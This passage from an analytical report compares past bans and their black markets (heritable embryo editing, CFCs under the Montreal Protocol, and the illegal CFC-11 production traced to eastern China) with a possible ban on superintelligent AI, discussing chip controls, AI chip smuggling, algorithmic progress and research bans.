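Of the cases in this report, heritable editing best tests the prediction that many small producers will secretly meet the demand that remains after a ban. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington has estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The other half of the procedure, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), is routine and accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023. In a statement from ISCT (2025), Bruce Levine, who chairs an ethics committee at one of the three organisations behind the 2025 call, worries about "an underground or overt market" for enhancement, but nobody has yet found one.

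Medical demand for heritable editing is tiny, mostly because an IVF clinic can test several embryos and implant a healthy one. If a disease requires two faulty copies of a gene and each parent carries one, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease, and the chance that four embryos all have it is 1 in 256. Screening is certain to fail only when every embryo must inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which Undark cites, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit from editing. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in India whose embryos would all inherit one blood disorder and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all inherit sickle cell disease.

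Enhancement could attract far more buyers. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry said there was little reason to edit embryos to prevent disease, and that almost everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. But no clinic can honestly sell one, because intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing.

Danger alone does not stop a black market, since people bought harmful spirits during Prohibition. But parents who pay for a healthy child gain nothing from a procedure that may cause a new disease, and at present a clinic can't tell them whether it has, because it can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If a fifth of the embryo's cells were unedited and randomly scattered, a test of five cells would miss them about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

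Making an edited baby also takes more people than running a still. Someone has to collect the eggs, fertilise and edit them, and transfer an embryo to the womb. Doctors who earn a good living from ordinary IVF would risk their licences, and perhaps prison, by taking part. However, a determined researcher can get past professional checks at least once, as He Jiankui did with a forged certificate.

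Stigma discourages even people who favour embryo editing from speaking publicly. A 2026 column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes scientists who privately want a more liberal approach but are too timid to say so. The taboo is weakening, however. Preventive's advisers now include a respected fertility specialist and a co-inventor of prime editing, another precise form of CRISPR.

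Heritable editing is harder to keep secret than it first appears, because an edited child carries the evidence for life and a scientist who wants fame has to reveal the work, as He Jiankui did. But a private clinic and a satisfied family would have no such reason to reveal it, and few people would think to compare a healthy child's genes with the parents'. The three known births are therefore a minimum, though a large trade would need advertising and would be hard to hide.

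No clinic is known to offer heritable editing in the 28 countries without a relevant policy, which suggests that law is not the main barrier. Better explanations are that the technique is unreliable, that embryo screening is an easy alternative, and that the few experts able to do the work disapprove of it. National bans probably still matter in rich countries, where most of those experts and potential customers live.

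### Restraint if the technique worked

Much of this restraint may therefore last only until the technique improves. Mitochondrial replacement, a related treatment, is a discouraging precedent. It replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, small structures with their own DNA, with a donor's. Daughters born from the treatment can pass the change on to their children. Britain legalised it in 2015. American rules blocked it, so a New York fertility doctor had an embryo transferred to the mother's womb in Mexico and announced the birth in 2016.

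Some advocates of embryo editing are considering the same route. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded team could do it within 12 to 24 months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive was looking at the United Arab Emirates, but Origin Genomics says it will work only in the United States and obey its rules. Preventive's adviser Paula Amato said in June 2025 that the technique would be ready in three to five years, while the organisations behind the moratorium thought the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

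Governments may also relax their rules openly. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicted that countries would diverge if heritable editing proved safe and effective. China's 2024 guidelines call any clinical research "irresponsible" for now but list conditions for allowing it later. Zou and colleagues found South Africa's guidelines of the same year more encouraging than those of other countries. A country that waited until its conditions were met would be ending its moratorium as planned. Companies are a harder test of restraint because they may not wait.

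### What carries over to AI

Grace noted that countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. Professional norms can evidently hold across borders without a treaty, at least for several years, though they depend on most of the profession disapproving of the practice. Leading geneticists condemned He Jiankui. But several leading AI companies, Aguirre points out, were founded specifically to build AI as general as human intelligence.

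Geneticists and AI companies also face different rewards. Geneticists can win prizes and attract patients by treating body cells without starting an edited pregnancy, so most of them give up little by following the norm. AI companies earn money from each step towards superintelligence, so AI lacks one of the conditions that Maas thought made restraint easier. AI also has no boundary as clear as the transfer of an embryo to the womb.

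Even that boundary does not stop the forbidden technique from improving. Base editing advanced through lawful medicine and laboratory research, and then worked better in embryos than the older method. A ban on superintelligence that allowed ordinary AI research would have the same weakness, because better algorithms and chips for permitted systems would also make superintelligence easier to build.

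## The Montreal Protocol and the black market in CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became easier to give up because chemists found replacements, whereas research has made heritable editing harder to restrain. CFCs were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, phased them out. It is one of the few treaties that every state has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Smugglers and illegal factories broke its rules on a large scale, which makes it a close parallel to Prohibition.

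### How the treaty works

The 1987 text required only a freeze on CFCs and then a cut of about half over a decade. Members tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence of damage grew. Rich countries had to stop by 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

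The treaty also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from them, and from 1993 members could not export CFCs to them. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and would lose more as others joined. This gave governments a reason not to stay out and host producers displaced by the treaty.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and could not easily afford to replace their equipment, so since the early 1990s rich members have covered the poorer countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. It still pays for work on other chemicals, including some CFC replacements that turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. In July 2026 members discussed an estimate that developing countries would need $1.2 to $1.7 billion for 2027 to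 2029 (Ozone Secretariat, *OEWG48*, 2026). In November they approved $695 million (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026), little more than half the lower figure.

### Why the producers came round

Eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. These figures come from accounts quoted in *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an online essay on past bans by a self-described non-expert. CFCs brought in only 3 percent of DuPont's sales. The company opposed a ban until 1986, when it had made progress on alternatives. The American government then began to push for a ban. European governments resisted until their own firms, such as Britain's ICI, had substitutes too.

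DuPont also stood to gain. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, which gave American firms an early start on alternatives they could sell in Europe if Europe had to switch. But the main replacement for the CFC used in refrigerators and car air conditioners was not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont had reason to think it could make the replacement, and a treaty would guarantee buyers for it even though it cost more than the original. By guaranteeing this demand, the ban helped create the substitutes that made it tolerable.

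The essay also gives much of the credit to Greenpeace, whose engineers built a CFC-free refrigerator within a few months in 1992. More than a billion such refrigerators are now in use, but the design came five years after the treaty, so it helps explain why the phase-out went quickly but not why governments agreed to it. Consumer boycotts better explain the early support, since they had reduced the market for CFC aerosols before the law did.

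### What it achieved

Reported world production of CFCs fell from over a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion* (2022) reports that countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty bans, and projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

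The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, blamed an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. It said recovery was still on track for later this century. Without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000, the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

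A legal exemption may now matter more than crime. The treaty lets factories use banned substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) estimates that typically 3.6 percent of production escapes, compared with 0.5 percent in its reference case, and that this could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. The treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

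### Smuggling in the 1990s

The first black market arose from the gap between the two timetables. Factories in China and India could lawfully make CFCs long after American and European ones had to stop, and Russia kept producing them past its deadline. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners designed for CFC-12, and converting one to the new refrigerant cost far more than topping it up with CFC-12.

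The United States also taxed CFCs, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, which was more than the chemical cost abroad. A smuggler who evaded the tax could undercut legal sellers and still make a large profit. Estimates from the time put illegal imports in the mid-1990s at roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year for the United States and several thousand tonnes or more for Europe. Customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value.

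Some smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal to import and hard to distinguish from new ones. Others declared that their cargo was bound for Latin America via Miami, then sold it in the United States. Some put CFCs in cylinders marked as a permitted refrigerant. Drivers also brought small cylinders of CFCs over the Mexican border.

American customs, tax and environmental officials formed a joint task force, which won dozens of convictions by the end of the decade. European governments were slower to prosecute. In 1997 the protocol's members agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of CFCs, so that officials could compare records across countries. Donor governments also paid to close Russia's factories, which stopped production in 2000.

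The black market in CFCs matches several of the five predictions in the Prohibition argument. Demand persisted, and sellers got CFCs from countries with laxer rules. But the demand came from old machines, and it shrank as people scrapped them. Demand for alcohol in the 1920s did not depend on aging equipment, and drinkers had no substitute that worked as well.

### The return of CFC-11

The second black market, in CFC-11, appeared after the worldwide ban took effect, so smugglers could no longer buy from a lawful producer. Manufacturers had used CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues detected the black market from air measurements at remote sites (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018).

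Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so the only large source should have been old foam, which slowly releases the gas. As that stock ran down, the amount of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen faster each year. But it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then about half as fast.

Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 again without reporting it. Changes in how the atmosphere destroyed or mixed the gas could have slowed the decline in its concentration, but the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by half, as one would expect from new emissions in the north. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii began to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Demolished buildings were an unlikely source, because the share of gas escaping from old foam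 each year would have had to double in fifteen years.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to model where that air had come from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Most came from Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* noted that its own investigators had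 already found widespread illegal use in the region's foam industry.

China announced tougher enforcement and inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. Inspectors found only small amounts of production, far less than the air measurements implied. But global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that the region's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level. Stricter enforcement is the most likely reason, and publicity may have deterred producers whom inspectors never caught. Scientists have not located the source of the rest of the global increase, partly because much of the world has no monitoring station nearby.

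### How much leaked

Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. The increase of 13,000 tonnes a year was just under 4 percent of the late-1980s peak of about 350,000.

That figure depends on what counts as leakage. Changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. But emissions should have been falling, so the excess is larger when measured against the expected decline. Foam also traps most of its gas for years, so the factories probably made much more CFC-11 than had escaped.

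| Measure of leakage | Tonnes a year | Share of peak emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in emissions, if the atmosphere explains half | 6,500 | 2% |
| Rise in emissions, main estimate | 13,000 | 4% |
| Emissions above the expected decline, 2014–2018 | 17,000–37,000 | 5–11% |
| Unreported production, 2013–2018 | 25,000–100,000 | 7–29% |

If the high end of the last row is right, the black market was very substantial. Yet if the illegal production has stopped, it will eventually add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine that other gases put into the atmosphere. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chlorine, so each tonne of CFCs that one factory doesn't make helps, even if other factories keep producing them. A ban on such a substance can therefore succeed despite a real black market.

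### Chips as the point of control

Frontier AI has even fewer essential suppliers than CFCs had. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced chips depend heavily on companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the chips. A small chemical workshop can make CFC-11 but not a leading AI chip. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to find than Biopreparat's laboratories were.

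*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, defends a proposed deal in which China and the United States would track AI chips. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections. Alexander compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden doctors and sometimes cause shortages but have not produced the raids and cartels that followed the ban on cocaine. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate than Xanax because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. Ordinary devices could not easily replace the chips, since training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, by the plan's own estimate.

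Smugglers already trade in AI chips, however. The United States restricts exports of the best ones to China, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That is enough to matter, since the AI company xAI opened one of that year's largest training sites with 100,000 chips. But buyers probably scattered the smuggled chips over many sites, so the total does not mean that anyone assembled a secret frontier laboratory.

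Those chips crossed a border between a country that forbids the trade and one that has little interest in stopping it, much as CFCs did in the 1990s. If China and the United States both wanted to enforce a limit, smugglers would lose their safest market. The return of CFC-11 suggests that some would keep smuggling anyway. It also suggests that outsiders need a way to detect violations without relying on a government's own reports, and air monitoring like that at Mauna Loa can't detect AI training.

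### Better algorithms as the stronger drug

The AI counterpart of the Iron Law of Prohibition is that limits on chips would encourage more efficient algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developers paused while a hidden project with a fraction *s* of their computing power kept improving its algorithms at that rate, the project would catch up after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months. A project with a tenth of their computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 53.

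The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the project with a hundredth of the computing power would take between just under three years and nearly eight to catch up. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, since researchers need computing power for experiments and fewer people would be working on the problem. But AI systems that do research themselves could speed progress up.

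If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why a research ban?* defends the website's proposal to restrict AI research as well. It argues that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, whom it compares to people who try to enrich uranium in a garage. The proposal would also forbid anyone to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a leading AI chip of 2024. The website's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* concedes that people could still study existing models for insights that would help them evade monitoring.

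The 99.9 percent is a guess, and even if it is right, the remaining people could matter a lot. Eight researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. But they worked at Google, with plenty of computing power and colleagues to build on the result, and an underground group would lack those advantages. A research ban would therefore probably slow progress considerably without stopping it.

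It would also be much more intrusive than rules for chips. Alexander's reassurance about surveillance applies to factories and data centres, not to people's thoughts or messages. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a committed government could deter such research at home, but thinks being highly confident that no illicit project existed anywhere would require monitoring that is "extremely scary in itself".

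### A substitute for superintelligence

CFCs were easier to give up because people wanted them only for what they did, such as keeping food cold, and other refrigerants could do the same. Narrower AI might be a similar substitute for more general systems if buyers mostly want particular results, such as new medicines or better translation. Aguirre, who opposes building superhuman AI, proposes building "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability.

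Carlsmith agrees that many safer designs may be possible, but guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than proponents of such strategies tend to hope. A company trying to replace an entire research department wants generality and autonomy, which the substitute leaves out. Armies and rival firms also want an advantage over each other, which a safe tool that everyone has cannot provide. One commenter on *What does it take to ban a thing?* doubts that a clear line separates the two kinds of AI, and expects companies with money at stake to rationalize crossing it.

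AI companies also have more to lose commercially than DuPont did. DuPont could give up 3 percent of its sales and hope to earn them back from replacements, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have built almost their whole business on frontier AI. A law that guaranteed a market for safer tools might still win over a firm that was good at making them, as the prospect of a treaty helped win over DuPont. But that firm would need to believe its tools could compete with what foreign companies were allowed to build.

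### When a small leak is too much

Even with a good substitute, some people would still try to build the banned technology, and a single project could cause a catastrophe, whereas the damage from CFCs depends on the total chlorine released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred projects are trying to build superintelligence and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. A ban that stops 96 of them, making it about as complete as the CFC-11 ban by the main estimate, cuts the yearly risk to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent, but the risk over five years is still 64 percent.

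A 4 percent leak was a nuisance for the ozone layer, but a leak of that size in an AI ban would probably end in disaster. The ban would still have delayed the catastrophe, which would take about five years on average instead of happening almost immediately. Those years would be valuable for the reasons Grace gave, and governments could use them to find the remaining projects. Hidden projects would also have fewer chips than open ones, which might lower the 5 percent at first, although better algorithms would gradually raise it again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years.
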